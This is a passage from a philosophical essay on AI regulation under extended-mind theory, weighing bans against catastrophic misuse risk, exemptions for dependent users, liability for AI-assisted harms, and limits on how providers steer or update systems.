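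In the AI example, this reasoning can support or oppose a ban. If misuse would kill someone, no number of people who merely prefer this model to another can outweigh that death, so the ban looks right. But the ban looks wrong if it would stop Helen from recognising her family in order to spare a million people some spam, because she would then be in Jones's position.

Risk makes the comparison harder, because nobody knows in advance who the victim will be. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends comparing the chances each person faces beforehand. Suppose that each serious harm kills one person in a country of 50 million. With the check in place, each resident's chance of dying this way is one in five billion a year, which is surely a smaller burden than losing a useful tool. Frick's opponents answer that someone will probably die if the risk continues for long enough,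 and that her complaint will be no weaker because we could not identify her in advance.

Catastrophic harm changes the result on either approach. Suppose instead that one successful misuse would release a virus that killed a million people. Even with the check, we should expect an average of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year, and the ban would save one expected life for every 98 users who lost the model. If all the deaths were in that country of 50 million, each resident's risk would be one in 5,000 a year, which is higher than an American's risk of dying on the roads. A rights theorist can accept the ban without adding up small losses, because each person's own life is at risk, including Helen's.

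However, a large enough imaginary disaster could justify banning anything, so much depends on the 1 per cent figure, which the example assumes. No one has measured the real chance that a model will help somebody start a pandemic, and evidence about cyberattacks cannot establish it. Alexy's formula rightly gives weak evidence less weight, but its scale for seriousness stops at 4, so one death and a million get the same score. A government that faces a plausible catastrophe should be allowed to act before it has proof, but it should set a date for lifting the restriction unless the evidence of danger gets stronger.

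### Finding out whose system counts

Exemptions for dependent users require someone to identify those users. Clowes and colleagues illustrate the problem with an employee of a cloud-computing company who sincerely wants to leave her customers' minds alone. She needs to know which files on her servers function as part of a customer's mind. She can't tell from the files alone, because the answer depends on how often the customer uses them and how much he trusts them. She therefore has to monitor his thinking to respect its privacy.

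A regulator planning a recall would have the same difficulty with a million users. Reading their conversations to find the few who depend on the system would be worse than most of the harms the exemption was meant to prevent. Letting users apply, as people already do for disability benefits, would be less intrusive. They could submit a doctor's letter or a record of how many hours they use the system, but not of what they say to it. Clowes and colleagues also mention trusted third parties that look after people's data, and one of these could confirm that someone depends on a system without passing on her records. For some products, a regulator would not need evidence from each user. It can assume, for example, that glasses designed for people with dementia matter a great deal to the people who wear them every day.

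Preventing misuse raises the problem again, because OpenAI's scheme relies on monitoring as well as identity checks, as Axios notes. If a conversation is part of a person's mind, scanning it for signs of a planned attack is a little like scanning their thoughts. An automatic classifier that blocks a dangerous answer and keeps no record intrudes much less than an employee who reads the conversation. Under the necessity test, a provider should use the classifier first and let staff read only conversations that raise a specific concern.

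### Responsibility for what the system does

The case of the recruiter whose AI system discriminated against candidates showed that people can be liable for what the tools that extend their minds do. Clowes and colleagues support this point with the example of Anna, an architect who works out her designs in specialised software. Most people would credit Anna, not the software company, for a good building, because she controls how the design develops. If she gets the credit for what she and the software produce together, she should also take the blame when it goes wrong.

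Suppose a man claims that the government may not take away his AI system because it is part of his mind, and then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. He cannot also claim in his defence that the system did it. If the system is part of his mind, he has a reason to be left alone until he harms someone, but he is fully answerable when he does. Supporters of a right to compute favour a similar arrangement, in which governments punish harmful conduct and leave computing alone.

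The argument for waiting until somebody has caused harm gets weaker as the harm becomes more serious and less reversible. Punishment works fairly well against fraud, but it works badly against an attacker in a country that will not extradite him, and it does nothing for the victims of a pandemic.

Users are not always to blame. If someone secretly drugs a man and he does something terrible as a result, we excuse him, even though his own brain produced the act. Clowes and colleagues point out that many systems are easy to use but hide how they work and what biases they contain. If a provider changed the recruiter's system overnight and it began to reject women, she could hardly have known, and the provider should be held responsible. Companies should not escape liability by declaring that their products are part of their customers.

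### Protection from providers

The case for protecting extended minds also supports regulating the companies that maintain them. Clowes and colleagues imagine an assistant that predicts what its user wants from her past behaviour. When she goes on a diet and decides to stop ordering takeaways, the assistant keeps showing her special offers and pictures of her favourite chicken dish, and eventually a pizza arrives that she never ordered. The assistant may only be slow to learn, but a provider that earned money from each delivery would have a reason to keep it slow. A rule against such steering would restrict the provider and give the user more control over her own mind.

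Sudden changes can harm users even when nobody intends to manipulate them. An update that only moves a program's functions to different menus can make a practised user slow and clumsy for a while. If Anna's software changed radically, she might begin to doubt her ability as an architect. Vold and Hernández-Orallo proposed requiring informed consent before every update, but Clowes and colleagues give good reasons why this goes too far. A user who relies on an app for facts about basketball wants the company to correct the app's mistakes, and would probably be annoyed if it asked her permission each time. If she refuses an update, the app may also stop working because the online services it depends on have changed. If the update fixes a security flaw, waiting for her consent leaves her exposed to attackers.

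A proportionality rule is more practical. A provider may install an urgent security repair at once if it explains afterwards what it changed. It should announce a redesign in advance and let people keep the old version for a time. It should ask users before changing how a system advises or persuades them, because such a change could alter their beliefs without their noticing.

Clowes and colleagues end with a harder case. A company tests a memory app on a small group of people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to rely on it. It then redesigns the app to run on many more devices and help millions, but can no longer afford to maintain the version the first group uses. Someone who only adds up benefits might sacrifice the first group, while an absolute ban on interfering with extended minds would stop the redesign and leave millions of other patients without the app. A pro tanto right allows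 the company to go ahead with this plan only if it has no milder option, and it probably has one. It could borrow against the new app's expected earnings and keep the old one running until everyone in the first group has learned to use the replacement.
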